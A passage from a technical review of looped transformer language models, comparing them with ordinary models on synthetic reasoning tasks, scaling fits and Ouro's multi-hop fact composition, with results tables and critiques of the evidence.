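S₅ and A₅ are equally hard in terms of complexity classes, but S₅ was much harder to learn in training. With one loop per move, 8 of 22 runs learned A₅, while no run learned S₅ under the standard training schedule. The difficulty appeared even with lists of only two moves. The smallest models learned how pairs of A₅ moves combine in about 4,000 training steps, but had not learned this for S₅ after 40,000. S₅ has 14,400 such pairs, four times as many as A₅. Zhang and colleagues then trained somewhat larger models on pairs alone for a long first stage, and all ten runs learned S₅.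 The training schedule had caused the failure, rather than any limit on what the network could compute.

Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, found a similar difference between looped and ordinary models. In their task, the model sees the links of a closed path through 16 nodes, listed in shuffled order, and must name the node a given number of hops from a starting node. If the links include 3→11, 11→6, 6→2 and 2→9, then four hops from node 3 lead to node 9. For a given question, training never supervised the nodes in between.

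The looped model ran four layers eight times, which gave it the same effective depth as the ordinary model's 32 separate layers. The looped model had 3.2 million weights and the ordinary model had 25.7 million. The table shows how many of five training runs learned to answer for every distance from 1 to 15 hops.

| Training | Looped model | 32 separate layers |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
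| Learning rate 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Learning rate 0.001, extra supervision at layers 8, 16 and 24 | not tested | 2 of 5 |

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. At a rate of 0.001, looping seems to give the model an ability that the ordinary model lacks even with eight times the weights, but most of that difference disappears at 0.0003.

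The ordinary model could also have represented a solution, because, as Merrill and Sabharwal note, a looped model with a fixed number of loops is a special case of an ordinary one. Copying the four layers eight times would give 32 layers that do almost the same computation, apart from a learned signal that marks the current loop. The first row of the table is therefore evidence about how easily training finds a solution. This matters in practice, because the looped model learned over a wider range of learning rates and usually needed fewer training steps. On paths of 32 nodes, it also did better in one of three runs, where it solved distances of up to six hops, while the ordinary model never solved distances beyond one hop.

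Weight sharing may not be the only cause. The looped model also started training with some of its output weights at zero, which can make a deep network more stable at a high learning rate. Removing the signal that marks the current loop made less difference, and three of four runs still learned the task without it.

No model with an effective depth of 8 or less learned the task. Greater depth was not always enough, since a 16-layer block run twice, for an effective depth of 32, also failed.

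### Equal scores, different steps

At the lower learning rate, both kinds of model answered nearly every question correctly, so Sesodia and colleagues could compare how they reached their answers. They trained probes on the state just before the answer to identify each node on the path. In the looped model, the nodes became readable one after another, a few layers apart. In the ordinary model, the three nodes leading to a four-hop answer usually became readable only from about layer 25 on, close together and shortly before the answer. But the probes read only one position in the text, so the ordinary model may have worked out the earlier hops at other positions and combined them at the end.

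The number of hops the looped models took per loop also depended on how many loops they had. On eight-hop questions, they took roughly one hop per loop with eight loops and several per loop with four. One run with 16 loops answered 99% of eight-hop questions correctly even though hops 2 to 7 never became readable.

Wu and colleagues found that the number of steps per loop can vary even within one model. Their model, supervised only on the final answer, learned to take eight hops in eight loops. It moved mainly one node per loop on some paths and mainly two on others. For a second model, which had learned to take eight hops in six loops, they kept the weights fixed and trained linear maps to adjust its state before one extra loop. One map made the loop advance one node in 99.6% of cases, and another made it advance two in 98.2%. The state that enters a loop can therefore determine how many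 steps the loop takes.

To test whether the looped model uses the nodes that probes can read, Sesodia and colleagues swapped in the state from a question about the same path with a different starting node. In two of the three runs they plotted, a swap after the second loop made the model give the other question's answer every time. That would also happen if the state contained only the other starting node, or already contained the other answer.

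A stricter test replaced the model's state with one from a question about a different path. If each loop continues from the node it receives, the model should start at the other question's node and follow the current question's links. It did so more often than chance in only one of five runs, and in at most 19% of cases in that run, compared with 6% by chance. The swapped state may have contained other information that conflicted with the current question's links. Even so, the evidence that each hop depends on the previous one is weaker than it appears from the orderly sequence of readable nodes.

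### Long problems without visible steps

Designers of looped models often cite length generalisation as a sign that a model has learned a procedure. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) tested this inference on two existing designs. The first, from Fan and colleagues, adds the input again in every loop and runs as many loops as the input has tokens. The second, from *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026), reads the input once and runs a number of loops that does not depend on the input's length. Kohli and colleagues had found that extra loops let such models combine more facts than they had in training, but that too many loops made the answers worse.

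In one of Liang and colleagues' tasks, the model starts from an entity and follows a chain of relations to other entities. Both designs could handle longer chains than they were trained on, but they used different mechanisms. The first kept the current entity at the answer position and attended to the next relation in each loop. The second stored each new entity at the position of the relation that led to it, so the newest entity was one or two positions further along the text after each loop.

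The first design passed the stricter swap test. Liang and colleagues inserted the current entity from another example, and the model applied the next relation from the original example to it. In one model this happened in 93.7% of cases at the 14th hop, while the longest chains in their main training runs had 11 hops. This is strong evidence that the model computed step by step on a problem longer than any in training.

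In the second design, as with HRM's probes, reading a fact from a state did not show that the next loop could use it. After further loops, the output layer still decoded one stored entity correctly in 96.9% of cases, but the model's score for the next hop had fallen from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding a single direction to the state raised that score to 0.698.

Other tasks gave a different picture. One was arithmetic with remainders, in which each step multiplies the current value by the next number in the list and adds 1:

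sₖ = (sₖ₋₁ · xₖ + 1) mod M

With M = 50, the first design solved lists longer than those in training, but most of the correct intermediate values were hard to decode until near the end. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the task, which can make earlier values irrelevant. If the last two multipliers are 10 and 5, for example, the first turns any value s into 10s + 1, and the second turns that into 50s + 6. Dividing by 50 then leaves a remainder of 6 for any s, so the model can ignore everything before those two steps.

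If the multipliers are drawn uniformly from 0 to 49, the last nine or so are enough on average to determine the answer. A model that had learned to use only the end of the list would then generalise well to lists of almost any length without carrying out all the steps.

This shortcut is not available when M is prime, because multiplying by a nonzero number then never maps two different values to the same result. The first design succeeded with all five composite values of M that Liang and colleagues tried, from 25 to 50. Among the primes, it succeeded with 11 but failed with 19 and 29. The size of M alone cannot explain these failures, since the design succeeded with M = 50. The intermediate values were also much easier to decode with M = 11.

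Liang and colleagues did not show that the M = 50 model ignores the start of the list, because they relied on the logit lens, which can miss stored values. A more direct test would be to change an early multiplier and check whether the state changes. Their result still means that we can't infer from a model's success on long problems that it carries out the steps, because the task allows a correct answer without them.

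Low accuracy doesn't rule out a step-by-step mechanism either. The model that followed relations step by step got 42 of 64 answers right on inputs of 20 tokens and none on inputs of 30. Its states had deteriorated along the way. Replacing the state at the answer position with one from a shorter input raised its accuracy on the next hop from 5.5% to 83.6%. Small errors can produce such a decline, since a procedure that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 11 steps in 80% of cases but 30 steps in only 55%.

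Convergence times can help here because they do not require longer test problems. Zhang and colleagues found that whether the frontier reached the end of the list at training lengths predicted accuracy on longer lists well, with rank correlations of 0.83 for S₄ and 0.90 for A₅. On a public test of running parity, all four of their models trained with one loop per bit solved every problem at 32 bits. Two still solved at least 96% of problems at 128 bits, while the other two solved none at 64 bits.

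### How far small models speak for language models

The argument about fixed points is mathematical, so it applies to a looped network of any size whose state settles, as some states in large looped language models do. The rule for the frontier's speed comes from observing models with at most 25 million weights, and it was clearest when training always allowed the same number of loops per step. Ordinary text has no fixed ratio of loops to steps, because one word may need several dependent steps and the next word none. When Zhang and colleagues trained S₄ models on a mixture of ratios, the frontier advanced about two positions per loop, a compromise that was too slow for the longest lists.

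The small models' training was also unusually helpful, because every step had one correct result and the examples covered both short and long chains. Sesodia and colleagues name both conditions and do not claim that the orderly steps would form without them.

Pretraining on text can also change the mechanism. Li, Guo and Andreas found that Pythia models pretrained on ordinary text tended to solve the shuffling task with a plain scan, while those that started from random weights usually worked out the parity of the arrangement first. A result from a small model trained from scratch may therefore not carry over to a language model, even on the same task.

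Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a larger looped language model, Ouro, which has 2.6 billion weights. The task was to remove pairs of opposite words from a list and name the pair removed at a given step. When they supervised every loop, the model made one removal per loop. When they supervised only the final answer, it had 255 of 256 answers right by the third of its four loops, even though some questions asked about the fourth removal. A large looped model can therefore learn either pattern, depending on which loops are supervised. These models were fine-tuned on an artificial task, so separate tests are needed to show how Ouro divides its work between loops on ordinary questions.

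## Looped and ordinary language models on equal budgets

A language model's scores depend on both the facts it has stored and how well it reasons. Looping adds computation without adding weights, so it might help reasoning more than memory. Several groups have tested this by training looped and ordinary language models and comparing them. The results mostly support it, but the size of the advantage depends on what the comparison holds equal.

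### Six layers run four times

Researchers comparing looped and ordinary transformers can equalise the stored weights, the effective depth, the training text, the computation used in training or the computation used in answering. An ordinary transformer cannot match a looped one on all five, because it uses each weight only once per token while the looped one reuses its weights. The ordinary transformer therefore needs more stored weights to do the same amount of computation per token.

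Suppose that a layer has 40 million weights and that every model trains on 250 billion tokens. By a common estimate, a model performs two operations per token each time it uses a weight, and training takes three times as many. Leaving out smaller costs, this gives:

| Model | Stored weights | Layers in a row | Operations per token in answering | Operations in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers, run once | 240 million | 6 | 0.48 billion | 3.6 × 10²⁰ |
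| 6 layers, run four times | 240 million | 24 | 1.92 billion | 14.4 × 10²⁰ |
| 24 separate layers | 960 million | 24 | 1.92 billion | 14.4 × 10²⁰ |
| 24 separate layers of half the width | 240 million | 24 | 0.48 billion | 3.6 × 10²⁰ |

If the looped model beats the 6-layer model, looping helps at a fixed size, but the gain could come from greater depth or more computation. If it beats the 24-layer full-width model, neither can explain the gain, because the two models differ only in their weights. The half-width model has the same depth and number of weights as the looped model, because halving a layer's width quarters its number of weights. But it does a quarter of the arithmetic, and its latent state contains half as many numbers.

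Researchers can equalise training computation by changing how much text each model reads, but then the models no longer have equal amounts of training data. The 6-layer model would have to read a trillion tokens, four times as many as the looped model, to use as much training computation. *LoopFormer* (2026) equalised computation by training its looped model for 34,000 steps and its ordinary model for 50,000, so the looped model saw about 8 billion fewer tokens.

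Models trained with equal computation can also use different amounts to answer. *Looped Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked words over several rounds. After the same total training computation, a 14-layer model that repeated two of its layers beat an ordinary 14-layer model by up to 8.5 points on grade-school maths problems. It also beat deeper models, with up to 21 layers, that used about as much computation per training step as it did. But to achieve the 8.5-point gain, it ran the two layers 16 times at test time, for a total of 44 layers in a row.

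### Reasoning scores and stored knowledge

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, compared looped models with ordinary models of equal depth and of equal parameter count, starting with artificial tasks. One layer run 12 times added 32 three-digit numbers correctly in 99.6% of cases, compared with 100% for 12 separate layers and 0% for one layer run once. On this task, depth accounts for nearly the whole difference, and sharing weights lowers accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

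They then trained language models on 250 billion tokens. The larger control was an ordinary 24-layer model with about a billion weights. The table shows the results for a 6-layer block.

| Test | 6 layers, run once | 6 layers, run four times | 24 separate layers | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 9.25 | 8.42 | 7.40 | 44% |
| Closed-book questions | 4.0 | 8.2 | 11.2 | 58% |
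| Open-book questions | 19.3 | 28.7 | 33.9 | 64% |
| Maths word problems | 17.7 | 29.8 | 29.3 | 104% |
| Reasoning primitives | 24.1 | 56.1 | 47.5 | 136% |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Closed-book questions require facts from memory, while open-book questions come with a passage that contains the answer. The reasoning primitives are small puzzles about variables, such as finding d when a=1, b=2, c=a and d=b.

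The last column shows how much of the gap between the two controls the looped model closes. For maths word problems, it is (29.8 − 17.7) / (29.3 − 17.7), or 104%. The looped model achieves about half of the gain from the extra weights in prediction and memory, and all of it in maths and variable puzzles. Saunshi and colleagues conclude that memory depends mainly on the number of weights, that many reasoning problems need depth but not many weights, and that looping biases a model towards reasoning.

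They also compared models at equal perplexity, using copies saved during training. On closed-book questions, a 12-layer block run twice followed the same trend as 12 layers run once. On open-book questions and maths, the looped model scored higher at the same perplexity, so better text prediction cannot explain its advantage on those tasks.

*CHASE* (2026) reports the same perplexity ranking for transformers and for Mamba-2, a design that processes text without attention. Models with 24 separate layers did best, followed by looped models, then unlooped models with the same number of stored layers as the looped ones.

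### Similar layers without a loop

The most surprising result is that the looped model beat a control of the same depth on the variable puzzles. The difference must therefore come from sharing weights, which changes what the model learns.

Saunshi and colleagues trained an ordinary 24-layer model with an added penalty that pushed each block of four layers to resemble the next. The blocks kept separate weights, but these ended up with a cosine similarity of about 0.98 or more. The model scored 36.4 on maths word problems and 57.2 on the variable puzzles, compared with 29.3 and 47.5 without the penalty. Its perplexity hardly changed, and its closed-book score rose from 11.2 to 12.5. The two models had the same depth, number of weights and training text, so making the layers similar was enough to raise the scores without a loop or extra depth.

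Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*, found another way to get such gains. They started with a shallow model and repeatedly copied some of its middle layers during training. The copies could then develop separately. At 1.7 billion weights, the better version of this method scored 48.0% on reasoning primitives and 18.2% on maths word problems. An ordinary model of the same final size scored 34.6% and 13.6%, although it used about a quarter more training computation.

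Three looped models with an effective depth of 24 scored between 33.8% and 41.2% on the primitives, and two of them beat the ordinary 24-layer model. But on maths word problems the three scored between 3.3% and 6.9%, far below the ordinary model's 13.6%. The model that ran a 12-layer block twice did worse on these problems than an ordinary 12-layer model, which scored 5.4%.

The maths gains were uneven in the earlier experiments too. Only the 12-layer block run twice clearly beat the 24-layer control, by five points. Le and colleagues point out that the looped models with 8, 6 and 4 stored layers differed from the control by −0.9, +0.5 and −4.5 points. The 12-layer model's lead also depended on which layers were looped. When Saunshi and colleagues kept four separate layers at each end and looped only the middle four, the maths score dropped from 34.3 to 28.3, even though the number of stored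 layers and the effective depth were the same. The gain on variable puzzles is therefore much better supported than the gain on maths.

### What another loop is worth

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured the cost of sharing weights in 116 training runs. Every model ran 20 layers in a row. The ordinary model stored all 20, while the looped models stored two layers at each end and a middle block of 8, 4 or 2 layers, which ran 2, 4 or 8 times. One equation described all the runs:

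L = E + A(N_once + r^φ · N_loop)^(−α) + B · D^(−β)

L is the model's error in predicting new text, and E is the part of that error no model can remove. N_once counts the weights outside the loop, N_loop those inside it, r the number of times the block runs, and D the training tokens. The remaining letters are constants fitted to the data. The exponent φ measures how much repeating the block helps compared with adding separate blocks. If φ were 1, a block run four times would be as good as four separate blocks, and if it were 0, the three extra runs would add nothing. The fitted value was 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53.

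A looped model with four ordinary layers at its ends and a four-layer block that runs four times applies 20 layers in total, so training it takes as much compute as training an ordinary 20-layer model of the same width with a billion weights. The looped model stores only eight layers, or about 410 million weights. Running the block four times is worth 4^0.46 = 1.89 separate blocks, or about 7.6 layers. Adding the four end layers gives 11.6 layers, or 58% of 20. The looped model should therefore predict text about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million weights trained on the same text.

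Schwethelm and colleagues describe each run as worth roughly half a separate block, but this average includes the first run, which counts as a full block. By the same formula, the second run adds 0.38 of a block and the fourth adds 0.23.

The exponent φ can also show whether a lower error comes from more useful loops. Schwethelm and colleagues reduced the compute needed for training by sending gradients back through only the last half of the loops, much as HRM's one-step gradient ignores earlier loops. This let the models train on about 30% more text, and their error fell. But φ also fell, from 0.45 to 0.38, so each loop had become less useful. Carrying two parallel copies of the state between loops also lowered the error, but raised φ to 0.65.

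The results so far concern the prediction of ordinary text. When Schwethelm and colleagues fitted the same equation to the error on particular tasks, φ was 0.58 for factual knowledge and 0.71 for reading comprehension. They found no reliable value for maths word problems or reasoning primitives, because looped and ordinary models differed no more than repeated training runs did. In a larger pair of models, the looped one's error was higher by 0.081 on knowledge, 0.050 on reading and 0.028 on maths, and about the same on the primitives. This matches the general pattern in Saunshi and colleagues' results, but doesn't reproduce the large advantage they found for looped models on variable puzzles. Schwethelm and colleagues trained their models less, so the advantage may appear only with more training.

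### Looping a block or single layers

A study from November 2026 held even the effective depth and the number of weights equal and changed only the order of the layers. Berghaus, Zela and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Adaptive Looping*, worked with models that choose from a fixed list of answers in a single pass. They added a loop to pretrained models and trained them further. Most of their controls used Von, a model with 28 layers and 395 million weights, in which nine middle layers run up to four times:

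hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (G(hₖ) − hₖ)/K

Here G is the nine-layer block and K is the number of runs. Each run moves the state only part of the way towards the block's output, and with K = 1 the model works like the original.

In StepGame, the main test, each story describes the relative positions of pairs of objects, and the task is to work out where one object lies relative to another. For example, if A is left of B and B is above C, then A is above and to the left of C. Training stories had at most five statements, and the longer test stories had six to ten.

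| Version of Von | Weights | Training computation | Layers run | Longer stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 395 million | 1 | 28 | 70.6% |
| Ordinary, trained for longer | 395 million | 6.0 | 28 | 74.9% |
| Ordinary, looped only at test time | 395 million | 1 | 55 | 70.7% |
| Separate copies of the block | 726 million | 5.9 | 55 | 84.3% |
| Looped | 395 million | 5.9 | 55 | 85.7% |

Extra training accounts for only about 4 of the 15 points that looping adds. Separate copies of the block do nearly as well as the loop, so most of the gain here comes from learning to use more layers, and sharing weights mainly saves storage. On the variable puzzles, by contrast, looped models beat separate layers at equal depth.

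Berghaus and colleagues then changed the order in which the looped layers run. If the block has layers A, B and C, looping it twice gives ABCABC, while looping each layer in place gives AABBCC. Both orders use the same weights the same number of times. On development data, looping the block of nine layers raised accuracy on longer reasoning by 8.7 points, from 70.0% to 78.7%. Eight versions that looped layers in place gained between 0.8 and 1.7 points. Some of these looped all 28 layers twice, which took 56 layer applications instead of 55.

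Splitting the nine layers into smaller blocks gave results in between. Two blocks, of four and five layers, gained 7.9 points, three blocks of three layers gained 5.9, and four pairs plus a single layer gained 4.0.

In two versions of the single-layer loop, the looped layers moved the state 3.0 and 6.8 times as far as a single run did, compared with 1.5 times for the block loop. Yet these versions gained only 1.1 and 0.8 points. Too little change in the state therefore does not explain why the single-layer loops failed, and the distance a state moves is a poor measure of how much the loops help.

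Berghaus and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, because in a block loop the later layers pass their results back to the earlier ones. Suppose layer A finds the next statement in a story and layer B adds its direction to the running total. The order ABAB can then combine two statements, while AABB can combine only one. This would explain the result, but the experiment did not identify what individual layers do.

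It also leaves open whether single-layer loops would work under other training. Von's layers were pretrained to take input from the layer before them, and looping each layer in place disrupts this. *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026) instead pretrained models from scratch with layers that could each repeat up to seven times. The one-layer adder shows that repeating a single layer can be enough when that layer is the whole model.

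### What a selective gain supports

In Berghaus and colleagues' tests of knowledge-heavy multiple choice, four runs changed average accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.0 points across their models. Looped models also do worse on closed-book questions than ordinary models of equal depth. Better recall or better general prediction should raise scores on factual questions too, so a gain limited to reasoning tasks is evidence against those explanations.

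The looped model's higher score on the variable puzzles does not show that it builds longer chains of steps. The puzzles need at most two look-ups, which six layers should be able to perform. A model that is better at copying from its prompt, or at understanding the task from five examples, would also score higher. Weight sharing may also make a solution easier to find, as it did in the path-following task, where most of the looped model's advantage disappeared at a lower learning rate.

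A more specific prediction is that the gain grows with the number of steps. Berghaus and colleagues tested this with StepGame stories of exactly ten statements, varying how many of the statements were needed for the answer. They measured the chain length at which accuracy falls halfway from its highest level to chance. Four runs raised this length from 4.4 to 8.6 statements for Von. Since all the stories had ten statements, longer text cannot explain the result, which makes it better evidence of multi-step computation than an average over many tasks. But the answer in StepGame depends on the sum of the moves along the chain, and a model could find the relevant moves and add them in parallel.

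Additional runs of the loop seem to make the same calculation more precise rather than correspond to separate inferences. For Von, using more and smaller steps brings the output closer to that of one continuous process. A more accurate numerical method matched the accuracy of eight ordinary runs with four uses of the block and no retraining.

Tests inside the models provide some evidence about the mechanism. When Berghaus and colleagues let the loop update only the statements needed for the answer, it worked about as well as when it updated the whole story, while updating only the irrelevant statements hardly helped. This shows which updates are useful in one trained model, but it does not show that each run of the loop uses the previous run's result.

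Kapl and colleagues used a trained version of the logit lens to decode intermediate states on variable puzzles. Accuracy kept improving into later layers in the looped and grown models but levelled off earlier in the ordinary model. The later layers therefore seem to contribute more to the answer there, though an answer can become readable late even if the model does not reach it through a chain of steps. These benchmarks also test both recall of stored facts and the ability to combine them, which Ouro's designers tested separately.

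## Ouro and multi-hop questions: storing facts and combining them

A group from ByteDance and several universities released Ouro, a pair of looped language models, in October 2025. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* that the two models match ordinary ones two to three times their size. They argue that looping helps a model combine facts rather than store more of them, and tested this on small models trained on artificial data.

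### Four loops and 7.7 trillion tokens

The smaller Ouro has 1.4 billion weights in 24 layers, and the larger has 2.6 billion in 48. Both run their whole stack of layers four times per token, which gives an effective depth of 96 or 192 layers. The output layer can produce a prediction after any loop, and the training loss includes the errors from all four. Training began with eight loops but became unstable, so Zhu and colleagues switched to four. Each model trained on 7.7 trillion tokens.

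The table compares the base models with Qwen3, a family of ordinary models from Alibaba. MMLU tests school and university subjects, BBH is a mix of reasoning puzzles, and the other two benchmarks test maths.

| Test | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| BBH | 71.0 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 77.7 |
| GSM8K | 78.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| MATH500 | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |

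Qwen3 is not a matched control for Ouro, because it trained on 36 trillion tokens of different text, while the later stages of Ouro's training concentrated on maths, code and worked answers. The models also differ in computation. With four loops, the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro model uses its weights more than 5 billion times per token, compared with about 4 billion for the smaller Qwen3 model. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) therefore treats such comparisons as a trade-off between computation and accuracy. In Zhu and colleagues' own small-scale experiments, ordinary models with equal effective depth scored higher than looped ones.

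Ouro's scores rose steeply over the first loops. The smaller model scored 41% on MMLU after one loop, 60% after two and 67% after four, then fell to 64% after eight. Zhu and colleagues point out that the gains were largest in subjects that need reasoning. Between the first loop and the fourth, the score in elementary mathematics rose from 31% to 79%, while the score in global facts rose only from 36% to 39%.

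Other subjects fit this pattern less well. Scores in high-school government and politics, which relies heavily on recall, rose from 39% to 80%, while scores in high-school mathematics rose only from 30% to 48%. Stopping a four-loop model after one loop also leaves its computation unfinished, so it may do badly for reasons unrelated to reasoning. Separating storage from combination requires tasks that test each separately.

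### Bits per weight

To measure storage, Zhu and colleagues generated biographies of up to 500,000 invented people, with random attributes such as a birth date, a university and an employer. A model cannot work out random attributes, so it has to memorise them. Specifying one person's attributes takes about 47.6 bits. Leaving out the names, which the full measure also counts, a model's capacity is

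R = N(47.6 − u) / P

Here N is the number of people, P is the number of weights, and u is the number of bits of uncertainty left about each person after training. If a model with 8 million weights trains on 500,000 people and is left with 15.6 bits of uncertainty about each person, it has stored 32 bits per person. That is 16 million bits in total, or 2 bits per weight.

The models had between 1 million and 40 million weights and saw each biography 1,000 times. They stored about 2 bits per weight whether they ran their layers once or four times, so looping did not increase the number of facts they could hold.

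### Nested arithmetic and three-hop questions

The first test of combination used nested arithmetic, with every result reduced to its remainder after division by 23. For example, + × 5 7 4 means 5 × 7 + 4 = 39, so the answer is 16. The model had to answer without writing intermediate results. The table shows accuracy on the longest expressions in each of three versions of the task.

| Stored layers and runs | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
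|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, once | 21.5% | 8.4% | 7.5% |
| 2 layers, six times | 98.1% | 96.3% | 78.0% |
| 3 layers, once | 75.4% | 29.8% | 11.0% |
| 3 layers, four times | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 6 layers, once | 84.7% | 59.5% | 20.0% |
| 6 layers, twice | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |
| 12 layers, once | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |

Looping helped at every size when the number of stored weights was the same. All the looped models ran 12 layers in total, so the last row, with 12 separate layers, is a control for depth. On 24 operations, three layers run four times beat 12 separate layers by 57 points, but six layers run twice did almost no better than the control. These figures are the best of three training runs, so they do not show how reliably each model learns.

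The second test used 500 invented people and 20 relations, such as "teacher" and "instructor". An example of a three-hop question is "Who is the teacher of the instructor of this person's teacher?" The models trained on between 2.5% and 25% of the 800,000 possible questions. Models with more loops needed fewer examples to answer the rest. A model with six layers run four times also learned faster than one with 24 separate layers.

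These experiments are better evidence than a benchmark average because the answers could not have leaked and the compared models had the same training. They also test storing facts separately from combining them, and looping improved only the combining. But the storage test showed every model each fact 1,000 times, enough for slower-learning models to catch up, so it rules out greater storage capacity, but not faster learning, as the explanation for the improvement.

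### Answers that change between loops

Zhu and colleagues also claim that Ouro's loops form a more faithful reasoning process than a written chain of thought. By their definition, the steps of a faithful process must be correct, and changing a step should change the answer. They had the model judge whether the two questions in each of 1,000 pairs from the website Quora meant the same thing, and checked whether its answer changed from loop to loop. They did not test whether changing the latent states would change the answer.

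The answers after the second and third loops agreed on 55.1% of pairs, and those after the second and fourth agreed on 36.1%. Probes on the state at the end of one loop could not reliably predict the next loop's answer. Zhu and colleagues also put a probe on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an ordinary model that writes out its reasoning. This probe predicted the model's final answer almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 where guessing scores 0.5. They conclude that the written reasoning hardly affected Qwen's answer, whereas Ouro revises its answer as it loops.

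The experiment shows that Ouro has not settled on its answer after two loops, but not that the revisions are reasoning. With only two possible answers, random guessing would give 50% agreement between the second and fourth loops on average. The observed 36.1% could come from a change in how often the model favors each answer. If "same" were the answer for 80% of pairs after the second loop and 27% after the fourth, the two sets of answers would agree on about 36% of pairs even if they were otherwise unrelated. The comparison with Qwen3 is also weak, because an answer can be predictable and still depend on the written steps. Testing faithfulness as Zhu and colleagues define it would require activation patching.

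### Facts that training never combined

Kohli and colleagues used patching on small looped models that had to combine facts stored in their weights. One of their examples is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The first hop goes from the song to John Lennon, called the bridge, and the second goes from Lennon to Yoko Ono.

An ordinary transformer has to look up the second fact in a later layer than the first. If only its early layers store the fact about Lennon's spouse, it stores both facts but cannot combine them. A looped model can look up that fact when it runs those layers again.

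A correct answer to this question would prove little if the question had appeared in training. A new question would also be a weak test if training had included other questions about Lennon's spouse, because the model could have learned to store that fact in its later layers. The stricter test uses facts that appeared in training only individually.

Kohli and colleagues built a set of 40,000 facts and kept 5% of them out of every two-hop training example. A four-layer model never learned to combine the held-out facts when its layers were run once. It learned to do so after about 7,000 passes through the data when they were run twice, and after about 2,000 when they were run four times. An ordinary eight-layer model, which has the same effective depth as four layers run twice, stayed at zero accuracy on the held-out facts however long it trained. It did identify the entity linking the two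 facts, but only around its seventh layer.

In the patching experiment, researchers corrupted the first hop of a question and then restored the original state at the first relation's position. In the looped model, restoring the state at any layer of the first loop helped recover the right answer. The answer therefore depends on what the first loop passes on. But the restored state can carry information about the first hop other than the bridge, so the test does not isolate the bridge as the cause.

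*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also found that ordinary models fail when the second fact was never combined with another in training. But looping does not always solve the problem. *DiscoLoop* (2026) reports a looped model that found the right bridge almost every time but still combined unfamiliar facts imperfectly.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found a more complete failure. Their plain looped model correctly answered at most 1.2% of two-hop questions about facts that training had not combined. It trained on two or four two-hop examples per fact, compared with nearly seven in Kohli and colleagues' data. A version that passes the bridge to the second loop in the same form as an input word correctly answered about 99% of these questions. When they passed on the bridge as an ordinary latent state instead, accuracy stayed at 3%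 or below, even though the first loop found the right bridge for at least 99.9% of questions. The second loop therefore has to receive the bridge in a form it can use.

The design reached that 99% when trained only on the answers. When trained on every word, as language models are, it peaked at 78% on average and then fell to 49%. It still recalled both facts, so it had become worse at combining them. This is a reason to be cautious about applying results from small models to Ouro.

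### Longer chains and too many loops

Kohli and colleagues also tested whether models could follow longer chains than those they had learned in training. They added a hop to the training chains each time accuracy reached 95%. A model trained with eight loops learned chains of up to 16 hops, an average of two per loop. With eight loops at test time it did poorly on longer chains, but with more loops it could follow up to 24 hops. Ordinary models with 8, 16 and 24 layers could not follow chains longer than those they had learned.

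An earlier version of the experiment had seemed even more impressive because models trained on up to 40 hops did well on 80-hop questions. But patching showed that they relied mainly on the last few relations, a shortcut like the one in the arithmetic with composite remainders. Kohli and colleagues removed the shortcut by rebuilding the data so that no relation leads from two different entities to the same one.

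With more loops, the correct answer's lead over the strongest wrong answer grew, peaked and then shrank. The peak was lower for longer chains, which leaves less room for error. Adding the input again at every loop did not prevent this overthinking. Varying the number of loops during training slowed the decline, and stopping the model once its answer was both stable and confident avoided some unnecessary loops.

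The results also depended on the starting weights. The main models began with some weights at zero, so each loop initially left the state unchanged. With ordinary starting weights, five runs of a five-loop model varied widely. One gained nothing from extra loops, and three improved at first but got worse with more loops.

### Easier learning or more steps

Looping could help a model combine facts by making a good procedure easier to learn, or by letting the model carry out more steps in a row when it answers. The looped models' 57-point lead in nested arithmetic came at equal effective depth, so it must come from sharing weights, like their lead on variable puzzles. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an ordinary model must learn the same operation separately at several depths, while a looped model learns it once. They also suspect that poor tuning or chance held back one of their 24-layer models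 on the three-hop questions.

Kohli and colleagues' two-hop result also partly reflects what the model learned. The eight-layer model could have answered the questions by storing every fact in both halves of its layers, but its training did not encourage this for facts it never had to combine.

The results on longer chains are better evidence that the model works in steps when it answers. In that comparison the weights stay fixed and only the number of loops changes, so easier learning cannot explain why the same model solves longer chains with more loops. The chains that needed extra loops were the longer ones, which fits a step-by-step procedure better than the possibility that extra loops only refine a rough answer. Both explanations can be true, easier learning and working in steps, since sharing weights can make a step-by-step procedure easier to learn.

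There is less evidence for Ouro itself, because Zhu and colleagues ran their controlled experiments on other, much smaller models. Mu and Wang (2026) found in *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* that the smaller Ouro model's accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 58% after one loop to 94% after three, while its accuracy on matching one-hop questions hardly changed. But the facts were in the prompt, so this result does not show that Ouro uses its loops to combine facts stored in its weights.

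## Huginn and other looped language models: the search for a hidden chain of thought

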